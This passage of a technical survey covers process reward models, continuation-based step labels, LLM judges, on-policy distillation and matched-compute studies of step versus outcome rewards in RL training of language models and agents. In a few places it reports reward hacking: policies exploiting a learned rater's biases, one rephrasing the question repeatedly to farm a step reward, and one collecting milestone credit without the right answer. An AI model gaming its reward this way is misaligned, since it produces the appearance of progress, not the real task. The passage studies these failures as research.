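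The PRM itself is a language model that predicts, after the last token of each step, whether the step is correct. If $r_i$ is the probability it gives to "correct" for step $i$, and the label $y_i$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big]$$

A PRM that gives 0.9 to a wrong step adds 2.30 to this loss, and one that gives 0.1 adds only 0.11. Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying its $r_i$, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each make 0.60. (Other ways of combining the scores matter more once an agent trains against them.)

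"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested its process reward model (PRM), which scores each step, by having it pick the best of many finished solutions. Its picks were right for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions to choose from, it was right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment with identical ones, and step labels again gave better results. They never trained the model that writes the solutions against the PRM, so their results don't show whether step scores improve training.

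### Where one step ends

Lightman and colleagues first trained their model to put each step on its own line, so that a program could find the steps. This division is convenient but arbitrary, since one line may hold a full calculation and another only a statement of what comes next. Liu and colleagues list alternatives such as scoring every token, merging neighboring lines, or using the model's confidence to choose where to divide the text.

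Scoring short steps locates a mistake more precisely, but many short steps mean little alone, and each one needs a label. Long steps mix good and bad work under one score. For agents, the turn is a natural unit because the environment's response marks where it ends. A turn can still contain a page of reasoning and a single short command, so Zhang divides rollouts into turns, turns into segments and segments into tokens. Zhang also warns that tokens, tool calls and writes to memory are not interchangeable units, and asks for experiments that check whether a method's results depend on the choice of unit.

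### Counting successful continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced human labelers with sampling. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To measure it, a model called the completer finishes the solution $N$ times from that step, and a program compares the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. This gives a soft label, which is the share of successes, and a hard label, which is 1 if there was any success at all:

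$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if some } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeed from the point just before a step, and 2 of 8 succeed from the point just after it. The estimated chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the step's credit is −0.5, an estimate of its advantage. *Math-Shepherd* labels don't measure this change. The soft label is 0.25, the estimated chance of success after the step, and the hard label is 1, which marks the step as good even though it removed most of the solution's estimated chance of success.

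The estimate is also noisy. With eight continuations on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22, so the true credit could plausibly be anywhere from −0.9 to −0.1. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

The method needs problems with known answers and a lot of computation, about 80 continuations for a ten-step solution. Wang and colleagues used it to label around 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems without human annotators. They then checked 160 steps by hand. With four continuations per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were right for 86% of them, but accuracy fell when they sampled more continuations.

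The fall occurs because extra continuations make a wrong step more likely to be labeled good. Suppose the completer still reaches the right answer 10% of the time after a wrong step, by luck or by repairing the mistake. The step then gets a good hard label with probability $1 - 0.9^4 = 34\%$ after four continuations and 57% after eight. On hard problems, a correct step can instead be labeled bad. If the completer has a 10% chance of success after a correct step, eight continuations will all fail 43% of the time.

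The labels therefore depend on the completer as well as on the step. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels, and that a completer not trained on the questions being labeled gave much worse ones. Soft labels got closer to human judgement as the number of continuations grew, but PRMs trained on them were no better.

### Progress under a different model

A high chance of success after a step may be due entirely to the steps before it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, give an example from search, where a program keeps only the most promising partial solutions. If it ranks them by chance of success, it can keep a step that lowered the chance by 0.05 and throw away one that raised it by 0.20, because the first started from a better position. They therefore score the change:

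$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$$

Here $\mu$ is the *prover*, the model whose chances of success are measured. It can differ from $\pi$, the policy being improved.

This score rewards progress rather than correctness. A restatement of the question, for example, is true but makes no progress. Setlur and colleagues also argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer, and a labeler who marks mistakes would penalize some of those. They think steps should be judged in training by whether they help.

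The choice of prover matters because the obvious candidates don't work. If the prover is the policy itself, its progress score is the advantage that outcome training already estimates, so adding the score makes the expected update larger without changing its direction. A very weak prover almost always fails and a very strong one almost always succeeds, whatever step the policy just took, so both give scores close to 0. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a strong prover's chance of success after each step, without subtracting its chance before the step, the policy learned to rephrase the question over and over.

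Letting the policy try $K$ times and keeping the best attempt gives a prover of medium strength. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the best of $K$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. When a step raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.4, the success probability for the best of 4 rises from 0.59 to 0.87, so the step scores 0.28, compared with 0.20 for a single attempt. For the best of 32, the probability rises from 0.999 to almost exactly 1, so the same step scores less than 0.001.

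The experiments fit this calculation. With a 2-billion-parameter policy, search worked better when guided by scores from the best of 4 attempts than from the best of 2 or of 32. A 27-billion-parameter policy benefited more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from serving as its own prover. In reinforcement learning, the smallest model was the best prover for both trained policies, although it soon became weaker than the policies it was scoring.

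The prover's chance of success is a potential in the sense of the 1999 shaping theorem. If each step were also credited with the progress of all later steps, the progress terms would add up to the final result minus a baseline, and the update would again differ from outcome training only in size. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting a step with $Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$, where the second term covers only that step's progress. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't extend to their method. The method relies on mostly the same steps helping both the prover and the policy, which their analysis explicitly requires.

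### A language model as judge

A language model can also check a solution and mark the wrong steps. The model must be good enough at the subject, but it needs no known answer or human labels. Researchers use its judgments directly or as labels to train a smaller, cheaper PRM.

The meaning of a step's score depends on the judge's instructions. In *VersaPRM* (2025), a good step has to be correct, easy to verify, appropriate given the previous steps and reasonable as a direction, even if the direction turns out to be wrong. A correct step that adds little is rated only OK. A step that takes extensive effort to check counts as bad, so a true but difficult deduction can get the same label as a false one.

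Many judges return one number for the whole solution, the position of the first wrong step. *STRIDE* (2026) has its judge comment on every step, and takes the earliest step whose comment identifies a fallacy. A judge can also supply a graded score if training needs one. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the probability the judge gives to the verdict "no error" as the score. Judges that reason in writing before they answer are typically better at selecting solutions than PRMs that output only a number, according to Liu and colleagues, but they take longer and cost more.

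Judges can miss a mistake or place it in the wrong step. They can also reject an error-free solution, which *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls an over-critical mistake. For problems with pictures, some errors come from misreading the image. *Grounding the Score* (2026) first extracted the facts in the picture and then discounted steps that relied on doubtful ones, and many judges improved without retraining.

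Locating the first error shows where the reasoning went wrong, but not how much the error reduced the chance of success or whether a later step corrected it. Estimating the chance of success after each step does show the reduction. However, the largest drop may come one step before the error, if that step made the error likely, and there may be no drop if the completer routinely corrects the error.

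### How good are the labels?

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained PRMs of the same size on labels from either continuations, a judge or people. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a PRM that approves every step gets 0.

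| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Labels from continuations were the best on the easiest problems and by far the worst on the olympiad problems in the last two sets. They can be compared directly with the judge's labels, because both methods labeled the same solutions. The human labels come from PRM800K, whose solutions a different model wrote, so the difference in solutions could explain some of their lead. The human labels generalized well, considering that they cover only MATH problems.

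When the same PRMs were used to pick the best of eight solutions, the order reversed. Continuation labels gave 65.9%, the judge's labels 65.3% and people's labels 64.9%, all slightly below a majority vote at 66.2%. This test counts only final answers. Zhang and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found that many reach the right answer through wrong steps, more often on harder problems. A PRM that doesn't penalize such solutions does well on this test. That probably helps explain why Wang and colleagues, who also tested by picking solutions, found their automatic labels better than PRM800K. They themselves pointed to having more data and to using solutions written by their own models.

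Labels that mark mistakes have an advantage on ProcessBench because the task is to find mistakes. The results show that the chance of success is a poor substitute for correctness, but they don't show that correctness is the better thing to reward, a claim that Setlur and colleagues dispute.

Zhang and colleagues got better labels by keeping a solution only if the continuations and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This filter kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels also clearly beat soft ones. Their final PRMs, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. On flawed solutions with a correct final answer, which an outcome check can't catch, the larger PRM found the error 58.1% of the time, while no PRM from outside this project averaged above 28%.

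OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87.9 as a judge with only a prompt. Models have become much stronger since then, so a good judge today should do better on such problems. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) still describes finding the first error as difficult even for strong PRMs and judges, but it bases this on benchmark results from 2025.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) confirms the weakness of continuation labels. It reports that a PRM trained on them averages 27.7 on ProcessBench, while one trained on progress, as in Setlur and colleagues' work, averages 36.6. The paper's own labels, which favor steps that move the model towards the known answer, beat continuation labels on all four problem sets.

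The evidence for agents is newer and harder to interpret. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tests how well six frontier models identify the step where a run first goes wrong, and trains a specialized judge called Scout for this task. The judge's answer also serves as a verdict on the whole run, since finding no mistake counts as predicting success. Accuracy on such tasks means little without a baseline. In 68.1% of the 116 flawed runs of AI research agents that *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) examined, the first error was in the first tool call. A judge that always chose that call would therefore be right 68.1% of the time on these runs, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

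*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tests whether a language model's judgments of actions help an agent succeed. At every step the agent proposes several actions, and a language model picks the one to carry out. Increasing the number of proposals from one to nine raised the success rate from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a set of customer-service tasks, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The model's choices are therefore better than chance, though the gains are modest for nine times as many proposals.

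### Scoring every token with a teacher

*On-policy distillation* takes its scores from a second language model, the teacher, without asking it for an opinion. The model in training, called the student, writes its own solution. The teacher then reads the same text and gives the probability with which it would have written each token. If $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, the next token $y_t$ gets the score

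$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_S(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher would have given it 0.8, the score is +0.69. If the teacher would have given it 0.1, the score is −1.39. The update then uses $A_t$ in place of an advantage.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* popularized this version in 2025, building on research from 2023 and on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Fu, Huang and colleagues list MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among later models whose developers report using it or a similar method. Ordinary distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote, so the student gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token of the student's own text, without needing a known correct answer.

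Averaged over the tokens the student might write, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_S}[A_t] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

This is never positive, and it reaches 0 only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so the student learns to imitate the teacher. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that the direction of the divergence also matters, because it penalizes the student for writing what the teacher would not, but hardly penalizes it for leaving out some of what the teacher would write. For example, if the teacher uses two methods equally often and the student always uses the first, the student's choice scores −0.69. A token scores −11.5 if the student gives it a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it a probability of one in a million.

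Computing the divergence exactly requires comparing the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation, comparing the models only on the student's most likely tokens. Most developers, however, use only the token the student wrote, as in the formula for $A_t$.

These scores don't measure correctness or the chance of success. A correct but unusual word gets a low score, and a mistake that the teacher would also have made gets a high one. The teacher also has to score text it did not write. A strong model that easily solves a problem from the beginning may still be a poor guide to the next word after a page of confused reasoning. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) stresses that the student determines where the teacher gives its scores, so a test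 of the teacher's reliability has to use the student's text.

### A hint that creates the teacher

*DemoPSD* (2026) describes self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information in its prompt, such as a verified solution. The student sees only the question. Tokens that the extra information makes more likely get positive scores, and tokens that it makes less likely get negative ones.

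Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, used a version of this idea on individual turns to train its coding agent in 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. In its example, the agent calls a tool that does not exist, gets the error "Tool not found" and continues. The training system then inserts a short hint into the text before that turn, reminding the model which tools are available. The model with the hint serves as the teacher for a student, which is the same model without the hint.

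Suppose the student gave the nonexistent tool a probability of 0.3 and a suitable real one 0.2, and that the hint changes these to 0.01 and 0.6. The wrong call then scores −3.4 by the formula for $A_t$, and the right one would score +1.1. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole rollout. The student never sees the hint, so it has to learn to act as if the hint were there. Cursor also applied the method to coding style and how the agent communicates, but does not report how much the method contributed to the finished model.

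The hint given to the teacher limits how good the score can be. When *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) gave the teacher only the final answer instead of a full solution, the student learned less. In one task that required base-9 arithmetic, the answer alone did not get the teacher to calculate in base 9, so its scores could not teach the student to do so. Too much information causes a different problem in tasks with many turns. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) points out that a complete successful run shows the teacher future actions that are irrelevant to the student's current decision, while the immediate error message may not explain what went wrong. In its method, a model reads the finished rollout and writes a short diagnosis for each turn, and the teacher sees only that diagnosis.

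Correcting individual turns also requires choosing which ones to correct. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) observes that most turns in a failed rollout were fine. Its method, HINT-SD, therefore reviews the whole rollout and corrects only the actions that contributed to the failure. When a tool is missing, an error message identifies the turn. A bad plan or a misread file is harder to trace, because a judge has to locate the first error and may be uncertain where it is.

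## Do step rewards speed up learning once their cost is counted?

A program can check a final answer against a known one with very little computation. Scoring the intermediate steps takes human labelers, a second model or many extra continuations, and the same resources could instead produce more rollouts with outcome rewards alone. Step rewards can therefore make learning slower for the same resources, even if they improve every update.

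### When success is rare

If an agent succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its rollouts, a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. For $p$ = 0.5% and $G$ = 8, this is 3.9%, so GRPO learns nothing from about 96% of groups.

An agent in this position has to search, and without guidance even a good search method may have to visit every state. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* how much a hint can reduce this search. The hint is a rough value $\tilde V(s)$ for every state, together with a factor $\beta$ such that the best achievable value $V^*(s)$ is at most $\beta \tilde V(s)$. Their algorithm extends a standard method that gives rarely tried actions a bonus. It makes the bonus smaller where the hint is low and caps the estimated value of each state at $\beta\tilde V(s)$.

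Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a maze, where going right has a value of 0.8 and the hint for the state on the left is 0.4. The value of going left is capped at $\beta$ times the hint. If $\beta$ is 1.5, the cap is 0.6, so the agent stops going left after some tries and never explores the states beyond. If $\beta$ is 2.5, the cap is 1.0, which is above 0.8, so the agent has to search the left half too. The number of tries before the agent drops an action grows at most with $(\beta \tilde V_{\max}/\Delta)^2$, where $\tilde V_{\max}$ is the largest hint and $\Delta$ is the margin between the better action's value and the cap on the other, which is 0.2 in the first case. After that, the number of tries needed to learn depends mainly on how many states the hint could not rule out.

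In simulated mazes, Gupta and colleagues gave their algorithm hints made by multiplying the true values by random factors. The hints helped a lot when half of the corridor led away from the goal, and much less when there was only one way to go. Very loose hints slowed learning where only a few paths led to the goal. Because the hints came from the true values, the algorithm got them without extra work and they were never badly wrong. The algorithm also uses them to limit its estimates and bonuses rather than adding them to the reward after each action. The result therefore shows how much good advance knowledge helps, and a typical step reward can't be relied on to help as much.

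Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested whether a finer reward can teach a language model an output that it almost never produces. One task was to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$, a problem from the AIME mathematics competition. The answer is 117. Under the outcome reward, a solution earned 1 if its answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Under the finer reward, a larger language model also checked each solution for five milestones, the last of which was subtracting the duplicate count of (0, 0), which the usual method counts twice. The milestones earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and solutions were penalized for circular reasoning and for not putting the answer in a box.

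In the other task, the model had to produce a particular 14-word movie quote, and partial credit depended on how many characters it would have to change to get the quote exactly right. For both tasks, the researchers also prepared versions of the models that had first trained on the right output, or against it.

| Task and model | Before | Outcome reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problem, 7B model | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
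| Same, first trained on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Same, first trained against the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quote, 7B model | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Quote, 1.7B model | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quote, 1.5B model | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Quote, 8B model | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit made a very large difference on the AIME problem and a large one for the 1.7B model. It did nothing for models that started at 0%, which weakens the paper's conclusion that a dense enough reward can teach behavior the starting model almost never produces. The model trained against the AIME answer did raise its average reward to about 0.6, the reward for reaching all five milestones without the right answer. When the model already produced the quote 3.5% of the time, the outcome reward was enough, after a plateau of about 40 training steps.

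Partial credit can also make a model less precise. A quote missing its last word still gets a reward of 0.94, and a model that had first trained on the quote ended up reproducing it word for word less often with partial credit than with the outcome reward.

The grader gave each rollout one number after it had finished, so these are not step rewards in the strict sense. The experiment shows that scoring outcomes on a finer scale can make training work when success is rare, but it doesn't test whether crediting individual actions helps further. The grader was also more accurate than most real tasks allow, because the researchers wrote its milestones for one problem whose solution they knew and tested the model on that same problem.

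### Reasons to reward only the outcome

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried process reward models, which grade each reasoning step, but dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, gives the reasons. In general reasoning, steps are hard to define and their correctness is hard to judge. A learned grader also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in DeepSeek's words, and has to be retrained as the policy changes. R1-Zero, the project's first model, learned from simple rules that checked its answers and their format.

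*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the same problem with another learned reward, a model that rated how helpful answers were. During training, performance on complex reasoning could get worse as the policy exploited the rater's biases. This is evidence against learned graders in particular. Counting successful continuations requires no judgement of correctness, so most of these objections don't apply to it.

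A theorem from the following month suggests that step rewards may also add less information than they seem to. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider an agent that learns from $n$ recorded rollouts. The record contains either the reward for every step or only the total $R_i$ of each rollout $\tau_i$. In the second case, their method fills in the missing rewards by searching a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions for the one whose sums fit the totals best:

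$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(r(\tau_i) - R_i\big)^2$$

Any algorithm that expects step rewards can then use $\hat r$. With high probability, the resulting error in the expected return of a policy is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a rollout. The coverage $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes an action in a state to how often the record contains that action in that state.

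One rollout's total can't determine its step rewards, because an error of +1 on one step and −1 on the next would cancel. The totals of many rollouts constrain the step rewards more, because many rollouts pass through the same state with different histories. For the errors to cancel in all of them, the sum of errors up to a state has to depend only on that state. The errors are then differences of a potential, which leave the best policy unchanged.

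The result is surprising because of coverage. Suppose a task has ten steps with two actions at each, the recorded actions were chosen at random, and the new policy always picks the first action. If the states don't depend on earlier choices, the new policy is twice as likely as random choice to take each of its actions, so $C$ is 2. It is 1,024 times as likely to produce its complete rollout, and the obvious way to analyze outcome rewards depends on this much larger number.

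The advantage disappears for language models. Their state is all the text so far, so two rollouts that have diverged never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues note that coverage then essentially reduces to the ratio for whole rollouts. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee becomes weak with either kind of reward. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, and its basic version needs a record that covers every policy the algorithm might choose. The amount of data in the bound grows with $H^3$, which is a million for a hundred steps, so "no harder up to polynomial factors" could still mean much harder in practice.

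The same paper proves that any policy's advantages can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best, provided the agent maximizes their sum. Rewarding each step with the chance of success after it can change which policy is best, as happened when Setlur and colleagues' policy learned to rephrase the question over and over.

When the agent has to gather its own data, the gap can be much larger. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show that outcome rewards are almost as good as step rewards, up to a factor of about $H$, if one fixed collection of data could cover everything the agent's policies might do. But they also construct two-step tasks whose reward depends on $d$ unknown parameters, where the number of episodes needed grows with $d^2$ under step rewards and exponentially with $d$ under outcome rewards. Theory alone therefore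 doesn't settle whether step rewards are worth having.

### Step rewards that GRPO already contains

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit, but rollouts on the same task often begin with the same words. In the earlier example, four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If the success and one failure share their first 50 tokens, the update applies both advantages to those tokens, for an average of +0.58. A method that scored the shared opening by its success rate of 0.5, subtracted the group's mean of 0.25 and scaled the difference as GRPO does would give those tokens the same credit.

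Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO in general acts as a process reward model, which scores individual steps. Their proof regroups the terms of the update so that each shared opening receives the average outcome of the rollouts that begin with it. They assume one update per batch and, unlike the original GRPO, equal weight for all tokens.

During training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six rollouts, 99.8% of the groups contained some shared opening. A single shared token counts as an opening, so this is weak evidence that the hidden step reward covers much of each rollout. The shared part grew as training converged. After it, each token gets credit only for its own rollout's outcome, so the result doesn't make separate step rewards redundant for long tasks in which rollouts diverge early.

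The hidden reward can also discourage good steps. If three rollouts scoring 1, 0 and 0 share an opening, and the whole group averages more than a third, training makes the opening less likely even though it led to the best result. The effect is three times as strong because three rollouts contain those tokens. Sullivan and Koller correct this by dividing each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this raised a Qwen model's average accuracy from 48.4% to 55.8% with one training setting and from 53.9% to 57.4% with another. A Llama model gained slightly with one setting and lost slightly with the other. Among ways to improve credit for individual steps, the correction is one of those that need the least computation, since it requires no extra rollouts and added about ten seconds to a training run.

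### The same budget for both

In November 2026, Singh, Chen and colleagues published *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, which examines step rewards with their compute counted, using 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They gave competing methods the same budget, measured in both generated tokens and GPU hours, and wrote down their main predictions before each study. Methods in the same study used the same prompts and test samples. Accuracy is the share of correct answers when the trained model tries each of 200 held-out MATH problems eight times.

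To compute their main step reward, they cut each solution at five fixed positions, let the model finish it four times from each cut, and credit each segment with the change in the success rate. That makes 20 continuations per solution. If these are on average half as long as a full solution, they add up to ten solutions' worth of text for every one that the model trains on. Continuations would then make up ten elevenths of all generated tokens, which matches the measured share of 91%.

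After the same number of updates, the step reward scored 1.5 percentage points higher than outcome-only GRPO. But 12.25 million tokens were enough for only 50 updates with the step reward, compared with 584 without it. When both methods used the same number of tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended 14.3 points lower with the step reward, and 14.9 points lower in a repeat with twelve new random seeds.

Comparing runs by token count exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a GPU can generate many continuations at once and the model never trains on them. With the same number of tokens, a step-reward run took 0.14 hours and an outcome-only run took 0.43 hours. When Singh and colleagues compared the two after 0.14 hours, the step-reward run was still 7.8 points behind.

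Using fewer continuations makes the reward cheaper and hardly any worse, because the randomness of continuations accounts for only about 4% of the update's mean squared size. The twelve-seed study compared three versions with outcome-only GRPO, which reached about 41%:

| Continuations per cut | Accuracy at the token budget | Deficit at equal tokens | Deficit at equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|
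| 4 | 26.3% | 14.9 points | 7.8 points |
| 2 | 29.9% | 11.2 points | 5.1 points |
| 1 | 34.3% | 6.8 points | 2.2 points |

The deficit with four continuations also appeared on the easier GSM8K problems and in smaller tests on three Qwen3 models, where it was 8 to 10 points at equal tokens.

In these comparisons, training with step rewards stops after less time than outcome-only training, so another study let four step-reward variants train for as long as outcome-only GRPO needed to use up its tokens. It also raised the limit on solution length from 380 to 768 tokens. With four continuations per cut, the step reward finished 3.3 points behind outcome-only GRPO. A variant that also trained on the continuations, to avoid wasting them, was 5.2 points behind because its updates took so long. A variant that took four optimizer steps on each batch was 1.1 points behind. The version with one continuation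 per cut, which used the least compute, was also 1.1 points behind, but the uncertainty ranged from 2.8 points behind to 0.5 ahead, so it is unclear whether this version is worse than outcome-only GRPO.

The researchers also tried a step reward that needs no continuations. A simple critic predicted the chance of success from the model's internal activations, and each segment got credit for the change in that prediction. With the same number of tokens, this method scored within 2 points of outcome-only GRPO. Fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and with the same training time, the method scored 1.2 points below GRPO.

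### The right direction and a worse model

One way to evaluate a step reward with less compute is to check whether it moves the model's weights in the right direction. Singh and colleagues isolated the part of the update that reweighting whole rollouts could not produce. They compared it with the same part of a separately estimated gradient of accuracy, which is the direction in which accuracy rises fastest. The average alignment was 0.84, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. When they shuffled the rewards within each solution, the alignment dropped to about 0.

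They then added the step reward to the outcome advantage in separate runs, with a learning rate ten times as high. With a step-reward weight of up to 1, accuracy after 32 updates was within 3 points of outcome-only training, but with a weight of 5 it was 12.4 points lower. During the heavily weighted runs, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% while alignment stayed between 0.969 and 1.000.

By this measure, the reward evidently did not start pushing the model in the wrong direction. The model's outputs became much more random, and its KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times that of the runs with a low weight. The researchers regard this as consistent with optimizing the reward too hard. A gradient describes only the effect of a very small change, so even a perfect one doesn't show how far training can safely go. The reference gradient also came from continuations, so it may share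 some of the step reward's errors.

### Other ways to spend the budget

The same study found a modest gain from choosing better problems. To avoid groups with identical scores, a filter screened 24 problems before each update and kept mostly those the model was likely to solve about half the time. This takes one quick pass over the problems and generates no text. With the same number of tokens, the filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the other four models showed no significant gain on the same problems.

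Even this gain came mainly from faster early learning. Most of the lead disappeared when training on Qwen3-0.6B continued to twice the budget, and doubling the learning rate of outcome-only GRPO worked about as well as the filter. If a step reward beats a poorly tuned baseline by only a point or two, a better learning rate may therefore produce the same gain without step rewards.

### How far the results reach

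The matched-budget study tested step rewards only on Qwen models and used its two Llama models only to test problem selection. All the problems were mathematics with numeric answers. In the main setting, the length limit cut off 73% of the first solutions, so the models were partly learning to finish within the limit. The scale was also small. All 1,668 runs together took 1,468 GPU-hours, while by the figures in *DeepSeek-R1*, a single training run of R1-Zero took about 101,000, on different hardware. In a sweep of 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, without matched budgets, no step reward beat outcome-only training either, but larger models remain untested.

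The study mainly tests step rewards that require generating continuations, which takes a lot of compute. Its matched-budget runs did not include a separately trained PRM or a language model as judge, both of which can score a solution without continuations. Other researchers have had better results even with continuations. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 method VinePPO reached PPO's peak accuracy in as little as a third of the time and outperformed GRPO. However, VinePPO used nine continuations at every reasoning step, models already fine-tuned on the task, and a different training recipe, and the new study adapted the method rather than reproducing it.

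The models in this study could also already solve a fair share of the problems, so outcome rewards gave them plenty to learn from. The 1.7B model had much less to learn from because it almost never produced the movie quote. The two experiments are compatible because they test opposite ends of the range of initial success rates.

### When step rewards pay

If a step reward makes each update $e$ times as effective but requires $c$ times as much compute, it speeds up learning for a given amount of compute only when $e$ is greater than $c$. In the matched-budget study, a test on the initial model put $e$ at about 1.56, so scoring the steps had to add less than 56% to the compute for an update. Sampling one continuation from each of five cuts adds about 250% in tokens, and sampling four from each adds about 1,000%. The true limit is probably lower than 56%, because the test overestimated the accuracy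 reached with all five rewards the researchers checked. By the same test, the critic was 1.36 times as effective per token, but it did not improve accuracy.

When success is very rare, the agent learns almost nothing per update from outcome rewards, so even a step score that takes a lot of resources to produce can be worthwhile. For this to work, the agent must sometimes get partway to a solution, and the score must reflect real progress, as the milestones for the AIME problem did. If the agent never gets partway, showing it solutions first may help more. On the AIME problem, a model that had first trained on the answer learned almost as well from the outcome reward as from partial credit.

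Step rewards are most likely to be worthwhile in ordinary training when the scores take little compute to produce. A PRM that reads each solution once adds little compute per rollout, but its labels and any retraining should be counted too. The benefit also depends on the resources each rollout takes. Another attempt at a short mathematics problem takes very little compute, while repeating an agent's hour-long task with tools takes a lot of time and compute. Such an agent may also get informative error messages without any extra compute.

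## When do rewards for each turn help agents that use tools?

A tool-using agent gets a response after every turn. A search returns results, a faulty command returns an error, and a booking changes a record in a database. A program or a language model can use that response to score the turn, which usually takes much less compute than sampling new continuations. Researchers have tested these turn rewards on shopping, customer service, web search and video editing. Some agents improved a lot, while others ended up worse than before training.

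### How a turn's reward enters the update

A common design keeps GRPO's outcome advantage, which is the same for every turn, and adds a weighted term for the turn. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, use the formula

$$A_{i,t} = \hat A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the score for turn $t$ of rollout $i$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that turn number across all rollouts on the task. The fraction is the turn term, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Every token in the turn gets the resulting advantage.

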